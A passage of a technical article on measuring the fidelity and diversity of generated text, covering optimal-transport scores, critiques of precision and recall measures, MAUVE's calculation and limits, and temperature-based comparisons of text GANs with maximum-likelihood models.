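κ = the average distance between two reference texts drawn at random, which may be the same text

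W₁ is the smallest average distance that the generated points must move to reproduce the reference set. Unlike the Wasserstein-2 distance behind the Fréchet distance, it doesn't square the movements. The scores are

fidelity = exp( −n / κ )

diversity = exp( −(W₁ − n) / κ )

For n, every generated text moves to its nearest reference text, even if they all move to the same one. For W₁, every reference text must receive its proper share. The difference W₁ − n is therefore the extra movement needed to correct the proportions. The exponents add up to −W₁/κ, so

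fidelity × diversity = exp( −W₁ / κ )

Dividing by κ makes the scores independent of the embedding's scale. A fidelity of e⁻¹, or 0.37, means that generated texts are as far from their nearest reference text as two random reference texts are from each other. Wang and colleagues treat this value as a loose lower limit for text with high fidelity.

Suppose the reference texts lie at 0 and 1 with equal weight. Two random draws are at the same point half the time and 1 apart otherwise, so κ = 0.5.

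| Generated texts | n | W₁ | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 99% at 0, 1% at 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Half at 0.2, half at 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1 |

Only diversity is low in the first row, and only fidelity is low in the third. In the second row, a few samples at 1 barely improve the diversity score, but they would raise recall defined by supports from 0.5 to 1.

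The last row shows that a high diversity score means little when fidelity is low. A generator that always writes the same text, halfway between the two reference texts, gets a perfect diversity score. Spreading its output over both reference texts takes no more movement than sending it all to the nearest one, and the diversity score measures only the extra movement. If all its texts were at 0.45 instead of exactly halfway, diversity would still be 0.90.

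Wang and colleagues tested the scores on M2D2, a collection of academic papers and Wikipedia articles sorted by topic. They made ten groups of ten topics. In each group, half of the texts on every topic formed the reference set. The other halves formed test sets covering one topic, two topics and so on up to ten. To compare the sets, they embedded the texts with a small encoder called E5 and summarised each set by 5 to 100 clusters.

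Diversity rose with the number of topics in all ten groups, by 0.013 to 0.025 per topic. Fidelity should have stayed the same, and it showed no significant trend in eight groups. The other two had small trends of 0.005 and 0.002 per topic.

In another test, they replaced the reference topics one by one with unrelated topics, such as astrophysics and art in place of computer science. Fidelity fell, as it should, but by slightly less than 0.01 per topic, or only about 0.1 after all ten topics had changed. On the Wikipedia groups, the precision and recall scores of Le Bronnec and colleagues gave results similar to those of the new scores, so these tests don't show a clear advantage for optimal transport.

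### Synthetic maths problems

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scores can predict how useful a dataset is for training. They took seeds from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems written by people, using between 0.1% and 10% of its training problems. GPT-4.1 then wrote variants of each seed, from 999 per seed for the smallest selection to nine for the largest, so that all seven datasets were about the same size. A newer OpenAI model wrote the solutions.

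The reference was another synthetic dataset, with one variant of every GSM8K training problem. Wang and colleagues chose it because GPT-4.1 and human authors write in different styles, and the difference in style could have hidden differences between the problems. The choice suits a test of diversity, but it means the fidelity scores measure closeness to other GPT-written problems, not human-written ones. The embeddings had no clear clusters, so Wang and colleagues compared individual texts in this experiment.

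They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on each dataset and measured its accuracy on the GSM8K test problems. Across the seven datasets, the correlation with accuracy was 0.973 for diversity (p < 0.001) and −0.670 for fidelity (p = 0.099, not statistically significant).

Seven datasets are too few to conclude that fidelity and accuracy are unrelated. The usual 95% confidence interval for the fidelity correlation runs from about −0.95 to 0.17, so a strong negative relationship is possible. For diversity the interval is about 0.82 to 1.00, but the datasets were designed to differ only in the number of seeds. Any score that rises with that number would also have predicted accuracy, as would the number itself. The experiment shows that the diversity score can detect repetitive problems even when their wording varies. Researchers would need to test datasets from different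 sources to show that the score can help a developer choose which dataset to buy or build.

### The case that all these measures are flawed

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that every current measure of fidelity or diversity is flawed. They tested six pairs of measures, including nearest-neighbour precision and recall, and density and coverage. They did not test the scores of Wang and colleagues, which came later.

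The tests use simple artificial distributions for which the right behaviour is known. One test shifts one of two identical Gaussian distributions in either direction, so both scores should peak where the two coincide and fall as they separate. Others add an outlier, remove or add clusters, or change the number of samples. A program decides whether a measure passes, and the measure must pass every variant of a test, for example in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. Most tests also have a stricter version, in which the score must come within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in extreme cases.

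The table gives the number of passes for three of the pairs. Probabilistic precision and recall replace the spheres' yes-or-no test with an estimated probability that decreases with distance.

| Measure | Correct general behaviour (14 tests) | Correct extreme values (13 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour precision | 8 | 2 |
| Density | 8 | 8 |
| Probabilistic precision | 9 | 2 |
| Nearest-neighbour recall | 5 | 4 |
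| Coverage | 5 | 7 |
| Probabilistic recall | 7 | 2 |

None of the other measures did better on general behaviour. All six diversity measures failed a test in which the real data had two clusters and the generated data had one broad cluster spread over both. For text, this would be like a generator that blurs news and fiction together.

All twelve measures also failed to detect a large difference between distributions in one dimension when the distributions were identical in many others. Räisä and colleagues attribute this to Euclidean distance, which adds up the differences in all dimensions, so chance differences in the other dimensions can hide the real one. In two of the tests with many dimensions, density reached about 200, although its value for identical distributions was about 1. When two distributions overlapped by 20%, no score was close to 0.2, and every score kept changing as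 the datasets grew beyond 1,000 points.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They say the measures can still be used to compare generators, if the evaluator checks the effect of dataset size and avoids measures with a known weakness that matters for the data.

### How far the criticism applies to text

None of the tests used text. Two of them concern tables of numbers, for example by checking whether a measure distinguishes rounded values from unrounded ones, and have little bearing on text embeddings. Even without those two, no measure passes more than 8 of the remaining 12 tests of general behaviour. Some other tests use distributions with shapes that text embeddings may never take, such as a ring around a sphere.

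The tests with outliers, missing clusters and varying sample sizes are relevant to text. Web corpora contain odd documents, and generators do drop whole kinds of text. The failure when only one dimension differs may be the most worrying for text, because embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a fault such as a contradiction in an otherwise normal article might change only a few of them. However, the topic experiments of Le Bronnec and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues show that precision, recall and similar scores can detect missing topics in real text, although topics are an easy case because embedding networks separate them well.

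Räisä and colleagues answer the objection that their tests are unrealistic by arguing that a measure that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complex ones. This is a good argument about outliers, which are simple to reproduce and common in practice, but a weaker one about unusual geometric shapes. They also accept that an imperfect measure can be useful, so their position is less sweeping than the claim that all measures are flawed might suggest.

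### Proposed repairs

In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) accept the criticism and try to repair density and coverage. In one of their examples, two of three generated samples lie in a crowded region and score 3/2 each, while the third is bad and scores 0. The average is 1, a perfect density score, even though one sample is bad. Clipped Density caps each sample's score at 1, which lowers the average to 2/3.

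It also caps every sphere's radius at the median radius. In the earlier example with human texts at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the median is 2, so the outlier's sphere shrinks to the interval from 8 to 12. The generator whose texts all fall between 13 and 17 then scores 0, compared with 0.5 for ordinary density. However, distances alone can't distinguish a corrupted document from a rare but legitimate kind of writing, so the cap may also reduce the credit given to a generator that reproduces the rare kind well.

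Clipped Coverage counts the generated samples in each real item's sphere, up to k, rather than only checking for at least one. Salvy and colleagues calibrate both scores to fall in proportion to the share of bad samples. A set that scores 0.8 does as well as a mixture of 80% good samples and 20% bad ones, which gives the score the kind of absolute meaning that Räisä and colleagues found missing. Salvy and colleagues report that the new scores also do well on the tests from *Position*. Their experiments used images and artificial data, so the calibration still needs testing on text.

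Another approach is to understand the existing scores better. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) puts most of the nearest-neighbour measures in the same framework as the curves of Sajjadi and colleagues. It extends measures that gave only the ends of a curve so that they give the whole curve, which would help assess a generator that writes one story in every hundred texts.

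For images, *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) proposes a simpler method, a version of the Chamfer distance that reports fidelity and diversity separately. It uses the distance from each item to its nearest neighbour in the other set. In the example with reference texts at 0 and 1, the average distance from a reference text to the nearest generated text is 0.5 when every generated text is at 0.5. This would show the collapse that the optimal-transport diversity score misses. But the average is 0 when 99% of the generated texts are at 0 and 1% are at 1, so it would not show the shortage of texts at 1 that the optimal-transport score detects.

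## MAUVE: one score from a trade-off curve

A single score is more convenient than separate precision and recall values for ranking many generators. MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues published in 2021, is the area under a curve that shows the trade-off between producing implausible text and failing to produce some kinds of text. The curve is a rescaled version of the divergence frontier, which Djolonga and colleagues had introduced a year earlier for generative models in general. Kornhardt and colleagues call MAUVE the most popular alternative to generative perplexity.

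### From two sets of texts to one number

The calculation has seven steps:

1. Collect human texts and generated texts, usually 5,000 of each.
2. Run every text through GPT-2-large and keep the network's internal state at the last token as the embedding.
3. Pool the two sets, reduce the number of coordinates, and sort the embeddings into k clusters with k-means. The default is k = 500.
4. Work out what share of the human texts falls into each cluster, and do the same for the generated texts. This gives two histograms, Q for human text and P for the generator.
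5. Mix the histograms in many proportions: R = λQ + (1 − λ)P, with λ between 0 and 1.
6. For each mixture, plot a point whose horizontal coordinate is exp(−c · KL(P ‖ R)) and whose vertical coordinate is exp(−c · KL(Q ‖ R)). The scaling constant c is normally 5.
7. Add the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) and measure the area under the curve.

The horizontal coordinate is low when the generator writes text that people don't, and the vertical one is low when the generator misses text that people do write. MAUVE is at most 1, and equals 1 only when the two histograms are identical.

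Comparing P with Q directly would often give an infinite KL divergence, because a single empty cluster can make it infinite. A mixture R avoids this because it contains some of both histograms. R is at least λQ in every cluster, so Q/R is at most 1/λ and KL(Q ‖ R) is at most log(1/λ). Likewise, KL(P ‖ R) is at most log(1/(1 − λ)). With an equal mixture, neither can exceed log 2, or about 0.69. As λ approaches 0 or 1, one of the divergences can still grow without limit, but the exponential turns a large divergence into a coordinate close to 0.

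Mixtures are also the best possible compromises between the two histograms. For any other distribution S,

λ · KL(Q ‖ S) + (1 − λ) · KL(P ‖ S) = λ · KL(Q ‖ R) + (1 − λ) · KL(P ‖ R) + KL(R ‖ S)

The last term is never negative, so no S can be closer than R to both P and Q.

Take an invented case with only two clusters. Human texts are split evenly between them, so Q = (0.5, 0.5), and the generator has P = (0.9, 0.1). The equal mixture is (0.7, 0.3), and the divergences are

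KL(P ‖ R) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.3) = 0.116

KL(Q ‖ R) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.3) = 0.087

With c = 5, the curve passes through the point (0.56, 0.65). Other mixtures give other points:

| Share of human text in the mixture (λ) | KL(P ‖ R) | KL(Q ‖ R) | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.037 | 0.223 | (0.83, 0.33) |
| 0.5 | 0.116 | 0.087 | (0.56, 0.65) |
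| 0.75 | 0.226 | 0.020 | (0.32, 0.90) |

The area under the whole curve is about 0.67, which is the generator's MAUVE.

### What the score does with simple faults

If the clusters separate news, fiction and garbled text, the invented generator A, which writes no fiction, scores 0.28. Generator B, which garbles 99 texts in 100, scores 0.005. If A wrote one story in every hundred texts, its score would rise only to 0.34, but its KL(Q ‖ P) would drop from infinity to 1.6. MAUVE is much less sensitive than a plain KL divergence to whether a generator produces a kind of text rarely or never.

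B's score is almost the lowest possible. With c = 5, two sets with no cluster in common score 0.004, not 0, because the mixtures always overlap with both sets.

Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that MAUVE is symmetric, so swapping the human and generated sets leaves the score unchanged. If human text were all news and a generator wrote half news and half fiction, the generator would score 0.28, the same as A, although its fault is irrelevant output and A's is missing output. This explains why MAUVE barely distinguished missing topics from off-topic articles in the test by Le Bronnec and colleagues.

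The curve contains more information than the area under it. Pillutla and colleagues tested Grover, a language model that writes news articles from a headline. Its smallest version scored 0.700 when it drew words from its full predictions and 0.701 with nucleus sampling, but the two curves differed. Nucleus sampling produced implausible text slightly less often but covered human news less well. Wang and colleagues accordingly place MAUVE between single distances such as FID and separate scores for fidelity and diversity.

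### The original experiments

Pillutla and colleagues first checked whether MAUVE reproduced known differences in quality. Four sizes of GPT-2 continued 5,000 web texts from their first 35 tokens, up to a length of 1,024 tokens. The models chose words by greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest word, by ancestral sampling, which draws from the model's full predictions, or by nucleus sampling. An "adversarial" method started each text with random tokens and then picked the rest so that its perplexity matched that of human text. These are the results for the largest model, GPT-2 XL:

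| Source of the texts | Generative perplexity | Self-BLEU | MAUVE | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.3 | 0.417 | 0.016 | not rated |
| Ancestral sampling | 31.9 | 0.360 | 0.882 | 9.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 14.1 | 0.413 | 0.940 | 15.7 |
| Adversarial method | 12.6 | 0.448 | 0.057 | not rated |
| Human text | 12.6 | 0.382 | | 47.3 |

Greedy decoding produces highly repetitive text, and the adversarial method produces unintelligible text. Both score far below the other methods on MAUVE. But the adversarial text matches human text on perplexity, and the Self-BLEU scores of greedy decoding and nucleus sampling barely differ.

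Model size gave a less regular picture, but MAUVE followed the raters through most of it:

| GPT-2 model | MAUVE, nucleus | Human rating, nucleus | MAUVE, ancestral | Human rating, ancestral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.878 | −15.8 | 0.589 | −27.5 |
| Medium | 0.915 | −3.4 | 0.373 | −30.8 |
| Large | 0.936 | 12.6 | 0.845 | −6.9 |
| XL | 0.940 | 15.7 | 0.882 | 9.0 |

With ancestral sampling, the raters preferred the small model to the medium one, and MAUVE also ranked the small model higher. Where the two rankings differed, the models being compared used different sampling methods. MAUVE ranked the medium model with nucleus sampling above the XL model with ancestral sampling, and the small model with nucleus sampling above the large one with ancestral sampling, but the raters preferred the bigger model both times. The raters saw at most 256 tokens of each continuation, while MAUVE used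 up to 1,024, so they may have missed some of the damage that ancestral sampling does later in a text.

The third check was text length. Generated text tends to wander as it gets longer, so a measure should give longer texts worse scores. MAUVE fell steadily with length for every model. A Fréchet distance between GPT-2-large embeddings improved with length for all four models under nucleus sampling, and generative perplexity moved up and down for two of them. The test somewhat favours the expected result, though, because each scored text includes its human-written opening. The opening makes up a large part of a short text and little of a long one, so a score could fall with length even if the model wrote equally well throughout.

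One exception was in news generation, where MAUVE was higher for ancestral sampling (0.794) than for nucleus sampling (0.750) with the middle-sized Grover model, although a trained classifier was slightly less accurate at telling the nucleus samples from human articles.

### Agreement with human preferences

The ratings in the tables come from 214 crowd workers, who compared two continuations of the same opening and said which was more interesting, which was more sensible and which was more likely to have a human author. Four models with two sampling methods each, plus human text, make nine sources and 36 pairs, and each pair received 90 judgements. Pillutla and colleagues converted these into one rating per source with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two ratings determines how often one source should beat the other, as in chess ratings.

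They then computed rank correlations between the ratings and each automatic measure over the eight generators, but did not include the Fréchet distance. The last column comes from the longer paper by Pillutla and colleagues, which used a slightly different estimator and moved each MAUVE score up or down by one standard deviation, choosing the directions that gave the worst correlation.

| Question | Generative perplexity | Self-BLEU | MAUVE | MAUVE, worst case |
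|---|---|---|---|---|
| More human-like | 0.810 | 0.595 | 0.952 | 0.857 |
| More interesting | 0.643 | 0.405 | 0.810 | 0.714 |
| More sensible | 0.738 | 0.524 | 0.857 | 0.762 |

Generative perplexity here means the gap between a generator's perplexity and that of human text. The worst-case adjustment left its correlations unchanged, so MAUVE's lead shrinks to 0.762 against 0.738 for judgments of how sensible the text is. With eight generators, that is the smallest possible difference between two unequal rank correlations. MAUVE's lead over Self-BLEU is much more reliable.

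The raters' preferences were also weak. According to the fitted ratings, they would pick human text over the best generator's as more human-like only 58% of the time, and over the worst generator's 69% of the time. They judged individual texts, so their ratings reflect fidelity, not diversity.

Kornhardt and colleagues reused the same ratings in 2026 with new samples from the eight generators. Replacing GPT-2-large with Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, raised MAUVE's worst-case correlation for human-like text from 0.857 to 0.881. Their own distance, SOL, reached 0.952 with Dream. With eight generators, these differences amount to only one to four steps in the correlation. The raters also saw only text written by GPT-2 or a person.

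Pillutla and colleagues also tested MAUVE without human raters, by comparing it with the accuracy of classifiers trained to recognise generated text. MAUVE's rank correlation with that accuracy was 0.956 for news and 0.893 for stories, higher than for perplexity or Self-BLEU.

### How far the estimate can be off

MAUVE has two sources of error, and the number of clusters moves them in opposite directions. With few clusters, different texts share a cluster and real differences disappear. With many, each cluster holds only a handful of texts, and the histograms differ by chance. Pillutla and colleagues derive bounds for a close relative of MAUVE, which averages the two divergences over all mixtures instead of taking an area. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with n texts in each set the total error is at most

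√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k

The terms with k/n come from sampling, and the 1/k term comes from clustering. Setting k near the cube root of n balances them, which gives about 17 clusters for 5,000 texts.

People generally use more clusters than this, and the default of 500 works better in practice. In the original experiments, every generator scored close to 1 when there were fewer than 100 clusters. The bound of 1/k holds for the best possible clusters, which would group texts by the ratio of their probability under the generator to their probability under human writing. Finding these clusters requires knowing both distributions. K-means groups texts by similarity instead, so it needs more clusters to reveal the same difference. The sampling error is also smaller than the formula suggests when a few clusters hold most of the texts.

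Even a perfect generator would be expected to score below 1 because of random variation between samples. For two independent sets of 5,000 texts from the same source, the usual approximation for small differences gives an expected score of about 0.96 with 500 clusters and more than 0.99 with 100. GPT-2 XL's score of 0.940 is therefore nearer to the practical maximum than its distance from 1 suggests.

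The longer paper reduces the effect of nearly empty clusters by adding 0.5 to every cluster's count. This raises low scores the most proportionally. GPT-2 XL with greedy decoding goes from 0.016 to 0.033 and the medium model with ancestral sampling from 0.373 to 0.446, while the best score goes from 0.940 to 0.955. Scores from the two versions shouldn't appear in the same table.

Pillutla and colleagues also tried three ways to estimate the curve without clustering. One counts how many of each text's nearest neighbours were written by humans and how many were generated. Another trains a classifier and converts its confidence into a ratio of probabilities. The last fits a Gaussian distribution to each set, as the Fréchet distance does. All three found the expected differences in quality and correlated with the human ratings. But the neighbour and classifier methods were slightly worse at finding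 good sampling settings, and the Gaussian method worked only with drastically fewer coordinates, so Pillutla and colleagues still recommended clustering.

The exact formula mattered even less. Replacing KL with related divergences, or the area under the curve with another summary of it, gave the same ranking. Some versions based on optimal transport, though, missed expected trends.

The embedding did matter, though most language models gave useful scores, and so did GloVe, an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector. Methods that compared strings of characters or worked without embeddings did not show the expected trends. In the original paper, scores based on RoBERTa had a rank correlation of 0.993 with those based on GPT-2-large, across twelve combinations of model and decoding method. The two rankings differed only under ancestral sampling, where RoBERTa put the medium model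 above the small one. This was the pair on which MAUVE's agreement with the raters had looked most impressive. The scores also differed widely in value. The small model with ancestral sampling scored 0.589 with GPT-2-large and 0.174 with RoBERTa, which read only the first 256 tokens.

### Right for the wrong reasons?

Pimentel and colleagues argue that MAUVE works well, but not because of its curve. In theory, MAUVE compares two distributions over texts. In practice it compares two distributions over clusters, and the difference between these is exact:

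KL(Q ‖ P) over texts = KL(Q ‖ P) over clusters + average KL(Q ‖ P) within clusters

MAUVE leaves out the last term, which can't be negative, so it can only make the generator look closer to human text than it is. With two clusters, one for news and one for fiction, a generator that wrote only one news article and one story, each half the time, would score as a perfect match for human text. With 500 clusters, MAUVE would detect this lack of variety but still miss smaller faults of the same kind.

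The Grover results suggest that the ignored part can be very large. The classifier recognised text from the smallest model with 99.9% accuracy, so the distributions of that model's articles and human articles hardly overlap. An exact calculation over texts would put MAUVE near its minimum of 0.004, but the published score was 0.700.

Pimentel and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to its own texts with two estimates made from samples. One estimate came from a 5-gram model trained on the generated texts, and the other from the share of texts in each cluster. For all four GPT-2 models, the 5-gram estimates had a strong positive correlation with the true probabilities, while the cluster estimates had a negative one. The clusters therefore approximate the distribution over texts worse than a very simple language model does.

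Pimentel and colleagues computed five divergences, including both directions of KL and the area that MAUVE reports, once from the 5-gram estimates and once from clusters. Every divergence nevertheless correlated better with the original human ratings when computed from clusters, and varied less between repeated runs. Among the cluster versions, KL(P ‖ Q) did slightly better than MAUVE's area. This is not surprising because the ratings were of fidelity, and ratings of diversity might favour a measure that accounts for both directions.

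### What the clusters encode

Because the clusters may explain MAUVE's success, Pimentel and colleagues tested which features of a text decide its cluster. They took collections of labelled texts, gave each cluster the most common label among its training texts, and predicted that label for new texts in the cluster. Clusters formed from ordinary web text, as they would be in MAUVE, predicted whether a review was positive or negative, provided there were many clusters, but didn't predict author or topic well. Clusters formed from the labelled collections themselves predicted both author and topic.

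The embeddings therefore contain information about topic and author, but whether this information affects the MAUVE score depends on the texts being clustered. In a varied web corpus, the clusters may reflect other differences, and a generator could then neglect a topic without lowering its score much. MAUVE is more likely to detect a neglected topic in a news corpus with a few clearly separate topics.

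They also altered human text and measured how far it moved from other human text, using 2,500 texts on each side:

| Change to the human text | Effect on the cluster-based divergences |
|---|---|
| Removing "a", "an" and "the" | Almost none |
| Cutting each text to a third of its length | Larger than removing articles |
| Exchanging the first halves of different texts | Noticeable |
| Removing all common function words | Very large |
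| Shuffling the words within each text | Very large |

Text without articles scored better than GPT-2 XL's output, although a reader would spot the missing articles in the first line and often need a paragraph to notice GPT-2 XL's mistakes. The clusters seem to reflect sentence structure and coherence much more than some surface errors.

Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage. Good generators rarely leave out articles, so a measure that is insensitive to such errors can better reflect the differences that remain. But the same property makes MAUVE easier to game. It also means that a MAUVE score is best understood as a comparison of how often two sets contain certain broad types of text, as defined by the embedding network and the corpus, rather than as an estimate of the distance between a generator and human writing.

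### Settings that change the score

The scaling constant c has the most visible effect on the score. The two-cluster example scores 0.67 with c = 5 and 0.98 with c = 1. Pillutla and colleagues chose 5 because it gives readable values for both good and bad generators, and they state that c never changes a ranking. That is certain only when one generator's curve lies above the other's everywhere. If the curves cross, the ranking can change, because a small c gives weight to the whole length of each curve, while a large c gives weight mainly to its best compromise.

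With 5,000 texts, every generator's score moved towards 0 when there were more than 2,000 clusters and towards 1 when there were fewer than 100. Rankings were almost identical between 100 and 5,000 clusters. Sample size matters partly because many evaluators use one cluster for every ten texts, so a smaller sample also means fewer clusters, which makes the score higher and less stable. Kornhardt and colleagues found that with this rule a diffusion model's score was still changing at 5,000 texts.

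Text length affects MAUVE because the embedding network may not process the whole text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a paper on generating synthetic text that protects private data, notes that earlier work in its field computed MAUVE with encoders that truncate text after 75 to 256 tokens, so the scores covered only the beginning of each text. Weaker encoders also gave higher scores to the same synthetic data. GPT-2's last-token embedding has the opposite bias, since changes near the beginning of a text barely affect it.

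### Scores near 0 and near 1

Papers on diffusion language models now often report MAUVE alongside generative perplexity, but recent scores show that it can easily fail to distinguish between models. In *Consistent Diffusion Language Models* (2026), models filled in texts with half the tokens already given. On three of four corpora, every score was between 0.90 and 0.99, regardless of the model or number of passes. On the fourth, the older Penn Treebank, no score was above 0.12. The paper attributes the similar scores to the given tokens, which are real text and count towards the result.

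*Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language* (2026) gives the same warning about its own scores. On a noisy web corpus, its models scored near the minimum when given only a 20-token opening and far higher when given real tokens scattered through the text. Some of the improvement comes from better writing and some from the real text itself, and MAUVE cannot separate the two. The paper treats its MAUVE scores only as supporting evidence.

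When diffusion models write whole texts, the scores can also cluster near the bottom of the scale. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) compared 5,000 samples with 5,000 texts from OpenWebText. Its new method scored between 0.011 and 0.014, and the older model between 0.010 and 0.011. The new method scored higher at every number of passes, but a score of 0.004 means no overlap, so by this measure both models' samples are almost completely unlike the corpus. More texts per cluster or a smaller scaling constant might have made the difference easier to interpret.

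*ELF* (2026) reports a MAUVE of 0.831 for another diffusion model on the same corpus. The gap between 0.014 and 0.831 may be weak evidence about the models, because almost everything else in the evaluations differed too. *ELF* used ModernBERT-large as the embedding network, cut texts at 512 tokens, and compared about 5,120 samples with a million reference texts. It also reported the best MAUVE among several configurations for each number of passes.

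*Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) recommends MAUVE on the grounds that, unlike generative perplexity, it cannot be "hacked" by tuning the sampling settings. But the settings do affect MAUVE. Switching GPT-2 medium from ancestral to nucleus sampling raised its score above that of GPT-2 XL with ancestral sampling. The switch also improved GPT-2 medium's text, but raters still preferred the text from GPT-2 XL. A developer who tuned the settings for MAUVE alone could therefore choose the worse generator.

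## Comparing generators across temperatures

MAUVE is not the only measure that depends on sampling settings. Any pair of scores for fidelity and diversity describes a generator at one temperature, and another temperature would give another pair. Caccia and colleagues report these scores on EMNLP2017 News, a collection of news sentences:

| Source of the sentences | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
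|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum-likelihood model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Real training sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 |

LeakGAN's samples share more phrases with human text than SeqGAN's do, but they also resemble one another more. With only one pair of scores for each model, we can't tell whether LeakGAN is the better generator or its training just made its word choice more predictable, as a lower temperature would. The maximum-likelihood model beats LeakGAN on both scores, but it can't be ranked against SeqGAN either.

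### The temperature sweep

If z_i is the model's raw score for word i, a temperature of T gives that word the probability

exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If three words have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

Caccia and colleagues propose sampling from each generator at several temperatures and plotting fidelity against diversity, which gives a curve for each generator. If one curve is better everywhere, its generator has higher fidelity at every level of diversity. If the curves cross, the better generator depends on whether a developer needs more diversity or more fidelity. Testing each generator at a single temperature gives only one point on each curve, which is not enough to distinguish these cases.

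### Each word or the whole text

Lowering the temperature amounts to raising each next-word probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. One might expect this to do the same to the probabilities of whole texts, but it doesn't. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, give an example with four two-word texts, two starting with A and two with B. At a temperature of 0.5, the two methods give these probabilities:

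| Text | Original probability | Temperature applied to each word | Temperature applied to whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the unlikely word | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| A, then the likely word | 0.40 | 0.471 | 0.542 |
| B, then one word | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.212 |
| B, then another word | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.212 |

A and B each have a probability of 0.5 as the first word, so no word-by-word temperature can favour either. Whole-text temperature favours A because A can lead to the likeliest text. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the difference as two formulas, here with p(x) for the original probability of text x:

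word by word: p(x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_n)

whole text: p(x)^(1/T) / Z

Each of Z₁, …, Z_n rescales the probabilities for one word and depends on the words before it, while Z is the same for every text.

Computing the whole-text version exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate it by repeatedly rewriting a text from a random position onwards and accepting or rejecting each new version according to its probability. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates that their method takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

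Zhang and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with a given entropy, whole-text temperature gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from the model. But when they approximated it by drawing ordinary samples and rejecting most of the less likely ones, human raters liked the results less than those of every word-by-word method tested. The approximation also discarded extremely likely texts, which are often repetitive, and for some prompts this removed nearly half the samples. That may explain part of the poor result. In another test, raters preferred text sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to ordinary samples with the same total probability, so word-by-word temperature must do something useful besides favouring likely texts.

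Caccia and colleagues found that two methods closer to whole-text temperature gave slightly better trade-offs on language-model scores than ordinary temperature did. They still recommend ordinary temperature for comparing generators, because one alternative slowed exponentially as its threshold rose and the other allowed only a few widely spaced settings.

### Maximum likelihood against text GANs

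Yu and colleagues had introduced a synthetic test along with SeqGAN. A small network with random weights plays the part of the human author, so evaluators know the exact probability of every text. They score a generator by the average negative log-probability of its samples under this network, the "oracle". Caccia and colleagues collected these results, where lower is better:

| Generator | Oracle score |
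|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL (a related adversarial method) | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a temperature of 1, the maximum-likelihood model has the worst oracle score of the models compared. At 0.4 it scores better than every GAN, and at 0.001 it gets its best score by repeating a single sequence. A better oracle score is therefore not enough to show that a GAN is the better model, since lowering the temperature also improves the maximum-likelihood model's score.

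The low score doesn't show that maximum likelihood is better either, because a developer could lower the temperature of a GAN too. Caccia and colleagues therefore varied the temperature of both kinds of model and added a diversity axis, the probability that each generator assigns to held-out sequences. The maximum-likelihood curve was better everywhere than the curves for SeqGAN, LeakGAN and their own GAN. Only CoT, a method with an objective similar to maximum likelihood, matched it.

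For the news text, they built a GAN that combined improvements from several papers and tried 300 training configurations. The maximum-likelihood model got only a sixth as many trials, but its curve was better on both the language-model score and the reverse score, which measures how well a model trained on the samples predicts human text. Its curve was also better on BLEU-5 and Self-BLEU-5. That result is less certain, because the scores for four of the GANs came from an earlier paper and Self-BLEU varies with the code and the number of samples used to compute it.

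These GANs start with maximum-likelihood training and then switch to adversarial training. In the experiments of Caccia and colleagues, the negative log-likelihood of held-out text jumped as soon as adversarial training began, which they interpret as a drastic loss of entropy. The jump could also mean that the model got worse in other ways. But a loss of entropy would explain why early papers reported progress, since it improves quality scores just as a lower temperature does.

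Raising the temperature during training doesn't seem to prevent this. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature. Those trained at higher temperatures adapted to them and generated less diverse text at the normal temperature.

### ScratchGAN and its conflicting scores

A GAN that starts from a maximum-likelihood model may never move far from it, so these results don't show what adversarial training could do alone. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a GAN, ScratchGAN, without maximum-likelihood pretraining. They credit its success mainly to large batches of samples, a reward after every word, and limits on how closely the discriminator could fit its training data.

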